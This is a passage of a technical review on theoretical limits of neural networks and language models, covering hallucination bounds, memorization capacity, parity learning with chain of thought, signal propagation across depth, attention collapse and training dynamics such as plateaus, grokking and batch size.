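Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that any model that generates statements outside its training data will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated, and that more data alone cannot prevent this. They assume that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. The second assumption rules out cases where a model could infer the truth of a new statement from what it has read, so the theorem does not cover arithmetic.

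### Storage capacity

Adding parameters lets a model retain more of the facts in the data, but no number of parameters lowers the bound for birthdays missing from the data. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports that models trained on artificial collections of facts stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even with each parameter rounded to 8 bits. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter, using a different measure of memorization. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits did not add storage.

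Storing a birthday as one of 365 possible days takes 8.5 bits, or about four parameters at 2 bits each. If a model of Chinchilla's size stored nothing else, it would have room for about 16 billion birthdays, twice the number of people alive. This leaves out the capacity needed to recognize which people the model has no information about. *Physics of Language Models* estimates that 7 billion parameters can hold more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. For Wikidata, a much larger public database, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. Scaling does overcome this limit, but the number of parameters must grow in proportion to the amount of knowledge stored.

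### The option not to answer

A model can avoid all these errors by answering "I don't know" when it has no information. In the birthday example, a model that did this for every unseen person would have a δ of about 0.2, and the bound would then allow an error rate of zero. It would predict its training text less well, because that text gives dates. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had only pretraining. Further training can make a model abstain, but it also makes the model less calibrated. Abstaining doesn't supply the missing birthday, but the model can look it up if it has a suitable source.

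Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after this later training partly because of how people grade models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise the score. To change this incentive without requiring a larger model, they propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. A guess with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected score of −0.6, worse than the zero for abstaining, while one with an 80% chance has an expected score of 0.2.

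### Parity and the missing gradient

Ordinary training fails to learn parity even though the data, unlike those for birthdays, contain the answer. In the parity problem, someone secretly chooses some of the positions in a string of d bits. Each string is labeled 1 if it has an odd number of ones in those positions, and 0 otherwise. The network sees many random labeled strings and must learn to predict the label of a new one.

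Any two parity rules that use different sets of positions agree on exactly half of all strings, so the 2^d possible rules are uncorrelated with each other. A rule that uses all the right positions except one therefore predicts the correct label no better than chance.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, showed what this does to the gradient, the slope of the loss that training follows. The only part of the gradient that depends on the secret positions is an average, over all strings, of the label times some quantity computed by the network. Because the rules are uncorrelated, the squares of that quantity's correlations with all 2^d rules add up to at most its own mean square. On average over the possible secrets, this gives

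variance of the gradient ≤ G²/2^d

where G is a bound on the size of the network's own gradients. For 30 bits, the signal about the secret is typically at most G/33,000. Random variation in an average over n examples is about G/√n, so detecting the signal takes roughly a billion examples. For 100 bits it takes about 10^30. A larger network may have a larger G, but G would have to grow exponentially with d to compensate.

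Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer, wide enough to represent every possible parity rule. With inputs of around 30 bits, it did no better than chance in a reasonable time. The difficulty comes from not knowing which positions the rule uses. If the rule always uses every position, a suitable recurrent network can learn it.

The result belongs to the theory of statistical queries, which covers any learner that sees only approximate averages over the data, not individual examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that if each average may be off by τ, one query can test only about 1/τ² possible rules. With 64 bits and an error of 0.001, the learner needs about 2 × 10^13 queries. For rules that use only k of n bits, *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) gives a bound that grows as n^k, which is close to trying every combination. This is manageable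 when k is small. There are only 161,700 ways to choose three positions out of 100, so the bound is consistent with the success of Michaud and colleagues' networks on puzzles of that kind.

The bound does not apply to a learner that can compare individual examples. Each labeled string gives a linear equation about the secret positions, and a little over 100 strings are usually enough to solve for 100 unknowns by the elimination method taught in school. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that even gradient descent can learn parity if it uses very small batches of examples and specially constructed starting weights. The limit therefore applies to training that averages over many examples from ordinary starting weights, not to neural networks in general. If some of the labels are wrong, elimination also fails, and researchers believe that parity is then hard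 for every method.

### How intermediate steps remove the obstacle

A parity over many bits can be computed as a series of parities over two bits. For 32 secret positions, one can combine the bits in 16 pairs, then combine the 16 results in pairs, and so on, for a total of 31 steps. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) proves that recurrent networks can learn parity efficiently if the training data include the results of these steps.

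Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved the same for a simplified one-layer transformer. If the training data include every step, a single gradient update on slightly more than d² examples is enough, where d is the number of input bits. At each step the model only has to find which two earlier values produce the next one. With 64 bits and 32 secret positions, it chooses from at most 4,371 pairs at each step, whereas there are about 1.8 × 10^18 ways to choose all 32 positions at once.

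Kim and Suzuki also trained such models on 100,000 strings of 64 bits. With only the final answers as labels, the model stopped improving almost immediately and did no better than guessing, and using several layers did not help. The model solved the problem when it had every intermediate result as a label and the correct earlier results as input. A model that had the same labels but built on its own earlier results failed because its errors accumulated. It succeeded once Kim and Suzuki added a check that blocked later steps while earlier ones were still unreliable.

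Several later results support the same conclusion. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) shows that written steps make parity learnable even when the labels are noisy. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that a transformer trained on the steps in stages can learn to compute parity without writing them out. The network could represent parity all along, but the supervision made it learnable. For the parity of all the bits in a string, *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) gives an upper bound on the error that grows exponentially with length for a single pass but only linearly with chain of thought. Because this is only an upper bound, it does not prove that the single pass must fail.

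The remaining difficulty is obtaining the steps, since whoever writes them for a parity problem must already know the secret positions. Rewarding a model for correct final answers is not an easy substitute, because a model that guesses 31 binary steps gets them all right about once in two billion attempts. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes this failure on chains of small parities, and its method avoids the failure by showing the model part of a correct solution. Ordinary text contains many worked solutions, so pretraining provides some of this supervision, but only for methods that people have written down.

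### Undecidable questions

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argued that no training can eliminate hallucination. Their proof uses a diagonal argument, a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor introduced in the 19th century:

1. List all the models in some broad class, such as all programs that finish in polynomial time. Include every state that each model passes through during training.
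2. List all possible questions.
3. Define the correct answer to the first question as anything other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second question as anything other than the second model's answer, and so on.
4. Every model on the list is now wrong about at least one question.

A small change makes every model fail on infinitely many questions. If the correct answer to question n differs from the answers of the first n models, for every n, then model n is wrong about question n and every question after it.

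This argument does not depend on learning, neural networks or size. The list could include every chess program and spreadsheet, and a larger model would just have a different place on it. The proof chooses the "correct" answers only to contradict the models, so they are not facts about anything. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not apply to a model that draws on outside knowledge, and that a model that never answers never hallucinates.

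Mohsin and colleagues give a version based on a natural question, the halting problem. If a model were wrong about only finitely many programs, a finite table of exceptions could correct it, and the corrected model would solve the halting problem. Since no algorithm can do that, every model that always answers must be wrong about infinitely many programs.

A model can have infinitely many questions it gets wrong and still rarely make a mistake in use. For example, a model that fails on every question longer than a million words, and on no others, fails on infinitely many questions, but hardly anyone will ever ask one. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, proved that enough good training data and a suitable algorithm can make the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily small. Their theorem assumes nothing about the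 structure of language, so it may require far more data than any real corpus contains. The birthday bound is more informative about errors in practice because it gives a rate.

### The five limits of Mohsin and colleagues

Mohsin and colleagues name five limits that they consider intrinsic to large language models. The evidence for them varies a great deal.

| Claimed limit | Main support |
|---|---|
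| Hallucination | Theorems, the strongest of which apply to all computer programs |
| Poor use of long inputs | Theorems with restrictive assumptions, and measurements |
| Weak reasoning | Measurements and an informal argument |
| Unreliable retrieval of documents | Measurements and an analogy with information theory |
| Poor coordination of text and images | Analogy with the limits for text |

The basic diagonal argument about hallucination is sound, but two of the other proofs have errors. The proof that every model fails infinitely often uses a formula that contradicts each model only once, although the version by Xu and colleagues is correct. According to another theorem, learning m unrelated yes-or-no facts with an error rate of at most ε requires at least on the order of (m/ε²) × ln(m/δ) examples, where δ is the allowed chance of failure. The proof is wrong because it uses a sufficient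 number of examples as if it were necessary. If all the facts are equally common, m × ln(m/δ) examples are enough to see them all, so for an error rate of 1%, the theorem overstates the requirement by a factor of at least 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

The results on long inputs are more specific. If one relevant token competes with many irrelevant ones for attention, its score must exceed theirs by an amount that grows with the logarithm of the input length. To receive half the attention when the other scores are all equal, it needs a lead of 6.9 among a thousand tokens and 13.8 among a million. This does not show that a model cannot meet the requirement. Mohsin and colleagues also argue that training data contain too few long-range examples, since less than 20% of the token pairs in one corpus are more than half a window apart, though the share would be only 25% even if every window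 were full. Their most direct evidence is a measurement showing that a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, trained on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, used only about 64,000 effectively. The measurement does not establish a limit for all designs, since Mohsin and colleagues list possible remedies, such as training on more long-range examples and changing how the model represents positions.

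Training on next-token prediction rewards valid inference wherever the next token depends on it, as in the earlier example of numbers followed by their prime factors. In their argument about reasoning, Mohsin and colleagues say that this training rewards plausible text instead, and they cite experiments in which the written steps had almost no effect on a model's final answer. Those experiments predate results such as the AI-produced proof that VP ≠ VNP.

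The underlying constraint on retrieval is that only a limited amount of text fits into a prompt, so a system must choose between a few highly relevant passages and broader coverage. Mohsin and colleagues add that the information about the answer decays as a system retrieves more. But in information theory, adding a passage to a prompt can never reduce the information the prompt contains about the answer. Extra passages can distract a model, but how much has to be measured and may change with better training.

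Mohsin and colleagues extend the argument to models that process both text and images, where they say text dominates training and the visual features adapt too little. This is a tendency of training rather than a bound on what it can achieve. They trace all five limits to undecidability, insufficient samples and finite information capacity, but for most of the limits the connection to undecidability is only an analogy. For example, when a model overlooks a sentence in a long document, an ordinary text search can still find it.

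## How signals change from layer to layer

A deep network can carry out long chains of computation only if information about its input survives from one layer to the next. If two different inputs produce identical activations at layer 50, they also produce identical activations at every later layer. To study how information survives or is lost, researchers treat the network as a dynamical system, with the layers as time steps and the activations as the state.

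### Order and chaos in random networks

Training starts from random weights, and their typical size determines whether small differences between inputs grow or shrink from layer to layer. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* for very wide networks in which each layer completely replaces the previous activations.

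Each neuron in such a network takes a weighted sum of the N outputs of the layer below, adds a random constant and applies an activation function, such as the S-shaped tanh. The weights have variance v/N. Suppose the network receives two slightly different inputs. Where a neuron's sum differs by δ, its output differs by about s × δ, where s is the slope of the activation function at that point. The next layer adds up N of these differences with random weights of either sign, so on average their squares add. One layer therefore multiplies the average squared difference by

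χ = v × (average of s²)

The logarithm of χ (chi) is twice the Lyapunov exponent, because χ applies to squared distances. If χ is below 1, the network is in an ordered phase, and all inputs end up looking the same. If χ is above 1, the network is in a chaotic phase, and similar inputs move apart until every pair is equally similar. In both phases, the deep layers lose information about how similar the inputs were. The boundary between the phases, where χ equals 1, is called the edge of chaos.

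Chaos also has an advantage. Poole and colleagues proved that deep random networks in the chaotic phase compute functions too intricate for any shallow network to reproduce efficiently.

Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, turned χ into a prediction about training. In the ordered phase, a small squared difference shrinks to χ^n of its size after n layers, which is a factor of e for every

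1/|ln χ|

layers. This depth scale is 9.5 layers for χ = 0.9 and 99.5 layers for χ = 0.99. (The chaotic phase has a similar formula, but it uses the slope of the rule at the final level of similarity instead of χ.) The gradient, which travels back down through the same layers, also changes by a factor of χ per layer in its squared size. At χ = 0.9, only 0.003% of it is left after 100 layers, compared with 37% at χ = 0.99. In the chaotic phase it explodes instead.

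Schoenholz and colleagues then trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on handwritten digits and small photographs. Networks learned if they were no deeper than about six depth scales, or about 57 layers at χ = 0.9 and 600 at χ = 0.99. The boundary had the predicted shape regardless of dataset, training time or optimizer, but the researchers got the factor of six from the experiments and had no explanation for it. The theory also predicted that dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, would remove the edge of chaos. In the experiments, switching off 1% of neurons limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers.

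These formulas assume infinitely wide layers. In a real network, the stretch factor varies at random from layer to layer, and the factors multiply. If each layer multiplied a difference by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, the average over many networks would stay constant, but a typical network would lose 1% every two layers. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, calculated that a tanh network of width N therefore needs a weight variance higher by about 8/N. At a width of 64, the typical squared gradient fell to 8% of its original size over 96 layers without this correction and to 83% with it.

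The uncorrected loss depends on depth divided by width. For a plain tanh network with the dimensions of the largest Llama 3.1 model (126 layers and a width of 16,384), Caesar's formula gives a loss of only about 1%. Networks that grow in width as well as depth can therefore avoid this problem.

### How the barrier fell

One way to train very deep networks is to start them at the edge of chaos, but residual connections are more common. They make each layer add a correction to the old activations instead of replacing them, so a difference between two inputs reaches the last layer even if the corrections contribute nothing. Suppose each of L layers adds a random correction, divided by √L, that multiplies the squared difference by 1 + 1/L. The squared difference then grows by a total factor of less than 2.72, however many layers there are.

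Normalization also helps by rescaling the activations to a standard size. *FoundationLayerNorm* (2022) describes how DeepNorm, a method that rescales the residual connections before normalizing, extended transformers to 1,000 layers.

The depth scale therefore limits plain networks with badly chosen starting weights, and a change of design removes this limit. The depth scale is also a poor guide to how well a network performs once it can train. *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (2023) notes that starting at the edge of chaos alone does not ensure good performance on new data. *The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2021) objects that this line of research never defines "signal propagation", and that strongly correlated inputs can still carry a signal. For example, two recordings with the same loud hum are strongly correlated, but a listener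 who subtracts the hum can still tell them apart.

### Why attention pulls tokens together

In a transformer, the tokens of a single text can also become too similar to each other. Attention works by averaging, and repeated averaging tends to remove differences.

Rigollet (2025), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, describes tokens as particles on a sphere. Normalization keeps them on its surface, and attention moves each one towards a weighted average of all the tokens, with closer tokens weighted more heavily. In three or more dimensions, the tokens converge to a single point from almost every starting arrangement. The proof uses a quantity that rises as the tokens come together. The system can come to rest only at a fixed point. Every fixed point except the single cluster is a saddle, and only exceptional starting arrangements lead to one.

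The theorem describes a much simpler model than a real transformer, with a single attention head, no feed-forward networks (the small networks that process each token separately), the same very simple weights at every depth, and unlimited depth. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) proves a similar result when each token can draw only on earlier ones, as in most language models. According to *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023), convergence is exponentially fast if the space has at least as many dimensions as there are tokens. In a related model from *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (2023), the tokens gather at the corners of a polytope, a solid with flat faces, instead of at one point.

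Even in the simplified model, full convergence can take a very long time. The weight one token gives another grows exponentially with their similarity multiplied by a constant β. If β is 9 and two tokens are at right angles, each gives the other a weight of about 1 in 8,000. Separate clusters can therefore persist through far more layers than any real model has. Rigollet considers these clusters useful because they group related tokens while keeping different groups apart. The tokens in ALBERT, a trained transformer that reuses the same weights in every layer, also become steadily more alike with depth.

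Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved a faster collapse for networks with only attention layers. The output approaches a matrix whose rows, one per token, are all the same. Such a matrix has rank one, so this is called rank collapse. Tokens that are nearly alike have nearly the same attention weights and receive nearly the same average, so the bound on their remaining difference is roughly cubed at each layer. Ignoring constant factors, a bound of 0.5 becomes 0.125, then 0.002, then less than a hundred-millionth. The proof requires small enough weights and fairly similar tokens at the start, but the collapse was more widespread in experiments.

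Residual connections can stop this collapse because they give information a path around every attention layer. Dong and colleagues proved that, with residual connections, infinitely many choices of weights preserve the differences between tokens at any depth. Feed-forward networks slow the collapse, but normalization does not help. Rigollet's model has residual connections and still collapses, because its fixed weights always pull tokens together. Reversing the sign of the values that tokens pass to each other would push the tokens apart. Since training can produce such weights, neither theorem shows that larger transformers must collapse.

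### The curse of depth

Residual connections keep signals from fading but can leave later layers with little influence. Most current language models use pre-layer normalization (Pre-LN), which normalizes each layer's input but not the running total to which the layer adds its output. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple estimate of the effect. If every layer adds an independent vector of length 1, the total after L layers has a length of about √L. After 100 layers the length is about 10, so one more layer turns the total by only about 6 degrees. Later layers could compensate by producing larger outputs, but a common training penalty on large weights discourages this.

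Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, removed single layers from several open models and tested them on MMLU. In Pre-LN models, removing one of the deeper layers often barely changed the score. In BERT-Large, an older model that normalizes the running total after each addition (Post-LN), removing deep layers did the most harm, though this was measured on a different test. Two models of 130 million parameters that differed only in their normalization showed the same contrast. *Mix-LN* (2024) found that gradients were weak in the early layers under Post-LN and in the later layers under Pre-LN, and proposed combining the two methods in one network.

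The theoretical explanation is less certain than these experimental results. Sun and colleagues argue that the variance of the activations grows exponentially with depth, so the deepest layers pass their input on almost unchanged. But their lemma shows only that the growth is between linear and exponential, and their argument depends on exponential growth.

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found that skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B affected the prediction of the current token but hardly changed the processing of later tokens. These layers therefore seem to refine one prediction instead of producing results for later use. They also found no sign that the model uses more layers for harder math problems or for questions with more reasoning steps.

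Csordás and colleagues also compared two separately trained Qwen models of different depths. Each layer of the shallower model best matched the layer at the same relative position in the deeper one. This suggests that the deeper model spread the same processing over more layers instead of adding new stages at the end. Many of these measurements used only ten math problems, and they describe existing trained models rather than what training could produce. Among 132 open models, deeper ones still tended to do better, even after Csordás and colleagues controlled for other measures of scale. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) also found, in controlled experiments, that deeper models used their layers less effectively.

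### Loss and the number of layers

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, measured how much additional layers reduce loss. They split the parameter term of the Chinchilla formula into a width term and a depth term, and fitted the new formula to about 200 of the original data points. The width term fell with an exponent of 0.98 ± 0.08 and the depth term with 1.2 ± 0.3, so doubling the number of layers roughly halves the part of the loss due to limited depth.

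Layers might transform a signal in three ways. Each layer might build more abstract features from those below, move the signal a small step along a smooth path, or apply its own noisy approximation of the same transformation. In the last case, averaging over n layers partly cancels the errors, so the extra loss falls as 1/n.

To tell the last two apart, Liu and colleagues trained small residual networks to imitate a deeper one. When every layer of the deeper network had the same weights, which produces a smooth path, the loss eventually fell in inverse proportion to the cube of depth. When its layers had unrelated weights, the loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to depth. Real language models resembled the second case, and their neighboring layers pushed the activations in largely unrelated directions. Liu and colleagues conclude that most layers reduce error by averaging.

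They acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same pattern. In their experiments, smooth paths also gave an exponent near 1 when training was incomplete. However, the result fits known scaling laws. The number of parameters, N, grows as width squared times depth, so if width and depth grow in proportion, both terms fall as N^(−1/3), close to Chinchilla's exponent of 0.34.

### The continuous limit

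When a residual network has many layers and each makes a small correction, its activations can follow an almost continuous path. Suppose each correction is multiplied by 1/L, where L is the number of layers. A network with twice as many layers then takes twice as many steps of half the size. If both networks approximate the same path, the extra layers make the approximation more accurate but do not extend the computation. The number of possible sequential steps still doubles, but each step changes the activations less, and a calculation such as tracking the cups needs layers that make substantial changes.

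Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*, proved that a class of residual networks approaches such a limit, including during training. After a fixed number of training steps, the difference between the network and its limit is at most a constant times

1/L + √(D/(LM)) + 1/√D

where D is the number of activations passed between layers and M is the width inside each layer. The first term comes from taking finite steps, the second from random differences between neurons and layers, and the third from the finite number of activations. With the best shape for P parameters, the bound falls as P^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many parameters.

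The table shows the values of the three terms for the Llama 3.1 models. They are calculated from the feed-forward network dimensions listed in a talk by Chaintron (2026), also called *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*.

| Parameters | L | D | M | 1/L | √(D/(LM)) | 1/√D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 14,336 | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.016 |
| 70 billion | 80 | 8,192 | 28,672 | 0.013 | 0.060 | 0.011 |
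| 405 billion | 126 | 16,384 | 53,248 | 0.008 | 0.049 | 0.008 |

The sum of the terms falls by slightly more than half from the smallest model to the largest, which has about 50 times as many parameters. These figures show only how the bound changes with the model's shape. The bound's constant factor is unknown and can grow extremely fast with the number of training steps and examples, so the theorem does not show how close a fully trained language model is to its limit. The proof assumes smooth activation functions, clipped gradients and no normalization, and it covers only a restricted form of attention.

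This result may be consistent with the finding that language models do not follow smooth paths. The second term describes random differences that average out over layers, and its square falls as 1/L, so a network could look rough from one layer to the next while its layers together approximate a smooth path. In either case, extra layers mainly make the shallower network's computation more accurate.

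The limit is a particular network, and nobody has calculated its loss for realistic cases. Training on more data, or for longer, changes the limiting network and may lower its loss. A network close to its limit is therefore like one whose parameter term in the Chinchilla formula is almost zero, while the data term remains.

In *Feature Learning in the Proportional Depth-Width Limit*, Li asks whether scaling laws simply measure how fast networks approach a limit. If the extra loss grows as the square of the error, an error that falls as P^(−1/6) would give an extra loss that falls as P^(−1/3), again close to Chinchilla's exponent. The match may be a coincidence, because P^(−1/6) comes from an upper bound. Chaintron and colleagues conjecture that the error in the network's output falls faster, as P^(−1/5), which would give an exponent of 0.4 for the loss.

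### Changing how layers combine

The continuous limit depends on how a network combines its layers. Li studies networks whose depth grows in proportion to their width. With suitable activation functions, random fluctuations in these networks do not average out, and the network approaches a random process instead of a fixed path. In a transformer modified using the same approach, tokens stayed distinct through about 150 layers at the start of training, while those in an unmodified one became nearly identical.

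For existing designs, Sun and colleagues proposed multiplying the normalized input of layer k by 1/√k, which slows the growth of the running total. This lowered the loss in models with 130 million to 7 billion parameters. However, *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that the change concentrated computation in earlier layers instead of making later ones more useful. Models that started shallow and gained layers during training used their later layers more.

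*LayerRoPE* (2026) compared several methods in networks of up to 512 layers. With Pre-LN, the loss stopped improving after 256 layers and was worse at 512. With the scaling that Sun and colleagues proposed, the loss got worse beyond 96 layers, and training failed from 192 layers on with Post-LN. The paper's own method had the lowest loss at every depth, even when each method used its best learning rate, although the 512-layer results come from single runs. The depth at which adding layers stops helping depends heavily on how a network combines its layers, so the plateau under Pre-LN is not a limit on neural networks in general.

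Chaintron's talk describes how the scale of the corrections also affects learning in residual networks. If the corrections are too large at the start of training, the activations explode. At somewhat smaller scales, the network can learn features, but each layer's own weights contribute almost nothing to the changes in that layer. Their contribution becomes substantial only when the scale is reduced further, to a critical value or below. A method called CompleteP uses this critical scale and allows settings tuned on a shallow transformer to work on deeper ones.

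Better scaling makes deep networks easier to train, but it does not force them to use extra layers for new steps of reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest changing the design to encourage this, for example by applying the same layers repeatedly. If such a design improved the returns to depth, the inverse law would describe today's transformers and their training, not depth itself.

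## Why training stalls and starts again

Even if a network can represent a good solution, training has to find it. Under gradient descent, the loss can stay almost flat for thousands of steps and then fall quickly, with no change to the architecture, the data or the learning rate. These plateaus occur within a single training run, unlike small gains between successive models.

### Waiting near a saddle

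*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solves a simple case exactly. The network has two layers of weights and no activation function, so it can represent only linear functions. Its training is still nonlinear, because the effect of each layer depends on the other.

With uncorrelated inputs, the task splits into independent features, each with a strength s. For one feature, let a be the weight from the input to the hidden layer and b the weight from there to the output. The network has learned the feature when a × b equals s. With a small learning rate η, each step of gradient descent makes these changes:

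change in a = η × b × (s − ab)

change in b = η × a × (s − ab)

Each weight changes in proportion to the other, so when both are close to zero, both barely move. The point where both equal zero is a saddle. Weights of opposite sign and equal size shrink towards it, while equal weights grow away from it. If both start at a small value x, they at first grow exponentially at a rate λ = ηs, and the plateau lasts about

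(1/λ) × ln(1/x)

steps. The product ab follows an S-shaped curve, and stronger features rise earlier. The table applies the exact solution to a network learning two features, with strengths 1 and 0.5. The learning rate is 0.001 and all the weights start at 0.001.

| Step | Strong feature learned | Weak feature learned | Squared error remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 4,000 | 0.3% | 0% | 99.5% |
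| 6,000 | 14% | 0.1% | 79% |
| 8,000 | 90% | 0.6% | 21% |
| 10,000 | 99.8% | 4% | 18% |
| 12,000 | 100% | 25% | 11% |
| 14,000 | 100% | 71% | 2% |

The error falls by almost 80% between steps 4,000 and 8,000, so someone who stopped this run at step 4,000 might wrongly conclude that the network could not learn the task. A second plateau follows, and it also ends with a drop in error. For the strong feature, the formula gives a wait of about 6,900 steps. Starting the weights at a millionth instead of a thousandth would double that wait.

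Saxe and colleagues note that every fixed point in this system is either a saddle or a best possible solution, so training does not get stuck permanently at a poor one. However, a network with fewer hidden neurons than features learns only the strongest features and then stops improving. This plateau is the limit for a network of that width, so further improvement requires more neurons rather than more training.

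Deeper networks can stall for much longer. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) studies networks with smooth activation functions in which some layers start with small weights, of size ε, and the rest start with weights of normal size. With one small-weight layer, the length of the first plateau does not depend on ε. With two, it grows as ln(1/ε), as in the linear network, and with r such layers, where r is three or more, it grows as (1/ε)^(r−2). If ε is 0.01, these factors are 4.6 for two small-weight layers, 100 for three and 10,000 for four. The total number of layers affects only a constant multiplier, so better starting weights can remove most of the delay.

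The theorem applies only when the inputs have some direct correlation with the target. A parity over two or more bits has none, so the theorem does not guarantee that a network learning parity will ever leave its plateau. Few proofs cover later plateaus. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), nobody has yet shown that deeper networks move from saddle to saddle throughout training.

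### Grokking

Another kind of delay appears only on test data. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small, artificially generated datasets. Some networks fitted the training examples but did no better than chance on new ones, then reached perfect accuracy on the new ones after much more training. The researchers called this grokking and found that it took more training on smaller datasets.

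Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (*Omnigrok*, 2022) attributed the delay to the overall size of the weights. Large weights can fit the training data in many ways, most of which fail on new data. The test loss is lowest at an intermediate size. A network that starts with large weights therefore memorizes quickly and then drifts slowly towards smaller weights, where it generalizes. Using this idea, they produced grokking on images, text and molecules, and eliminated it on artificial data.

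The drift often comes from weight decay, a common training penalty that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, estimate the delay as

(1 / (learning rate × weight decay)) × ln(V1/V2)

up to a constant factor, where V1 is the sum of the squared weights when the network has memorized the data and V2 is the sum after it generalizes. In their experiments the ratio ranged from 7.5 to 28.5. If the learning rate times the weight decay is 0.001, this gives about 2,000 to 3,300 steps. Across 293 runs on small arithmetic and parity tasks, the delay varied with the learning rate and weight decay much as predicted. The derivation assumes that the network is nearly linear in its weights, though, and the networks were much narrower than the proof of that assumption requires.

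Other models give different formulas for the delay. In the solvable model of *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026), the delay grows with the number of training examples, and in some settings the model almost certainly never reaches the test target. So a flat test curve does not show whether the model will generalize later. Network size also matters. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) treats grokking as a race between memorizing and generalizing, and looks for the smallest network that memorizes first in all ten repetitions of an experiment.

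*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) found that language models memorized different groups of examples at different times, so there was no single moment when a model had memorized most of its data and then generalized. Scores on related benchmarks rose after the loss on each group had levelled off, and the training loss could not predict these gains.

### The edge of stability

On a bowl-shaped loss, gradient descent is stable only while the curvature is below 2 divided by the learning rate. With a curvature of 20 and a learning rate of 0.09, the weights overshoot the bottom at each step but still get closer to it, and after 20 steps 1% of the distance remains. At a learning rate of 0.11, the distance after 20 steps is 38 times the starting distance.

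A real network's loss has a different curvature in each direction, and the largest curvature, called the sharpness, changes during training. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that sharpness tends to rise until it reaches the threshold. When they trained an image classifier with extremely small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,228. To keep that sharpness below the threshold throughout training, the learning rate would have to be less than 0.0009.

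According to the simple calculation, a network should diverge once its sharpness crosses the threshold. In one experiment, the weights did begin to swing back and forth by growing amounts, and the loss spiked after about 215 steps. But the loss then continued to fall unevenly while the sharpness stayed close to the threshold. Cohen and colleagues call this the edge of stability. When they raised the threshold by lowering the learning rate partway through a run, the sharpness immediately started rising again.

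Training below the threshold is possible but slow. One network needed 3,700 steps at a learning rate small enough to stay below it, but only 1,000 at a larger one. The threshold correctly predicts when the swings begin, but not where training ends up, because the loss is bowl-shaped only over short distances. Sharpness rose less in wider networks, so the threshold does not appear to become a barrier to scale. These experiments computed each step from the whole training set. When each step uses a random sample, as in practice, sharpness does not settle at a fixed value, although the learning rate and sample size still influence it.

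### The critical batch size

The batch size is the number of examples or tokens used for one step. A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of the slope of the loss, and many chips can process its parts in parallel. While the estimates are noisy, doubling the batch roughly halves the number of steps needed. Once they are accurate, a larger batch changes the direction of each step very little, so it saves few steps, and the remaining steps must still run one after another.

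A formula from 2018, which Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, restates, describes the trade-off for reaching a given loss:

(K/Kmin − 1) × (D/Dmin − 1) = 1

K is the number of steps and D the number of training tokens, and Kmin and Dmin are the smallest values of each that could suffice. The critical batch size is Dmin/Kmin. A run at this size takes twice the minimum steps and twice the minimum data. At ten times the critical size, a run takes 1.1 times the minimum steps but 11 times the minimum data, so most of the extra computation is wasted.

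Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, directly measured the critical batch size of OLMo, a family of open language models. They took saved copies of two models from different points in training and trained each copy for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes. The critical size, the largest that did not noticeably raise the loss, was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 17 million tokens. Results were similar for the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter models. Starting with a small batch and doubling it twice during training cut the number of steps by 43% and slightly improved the final loss.

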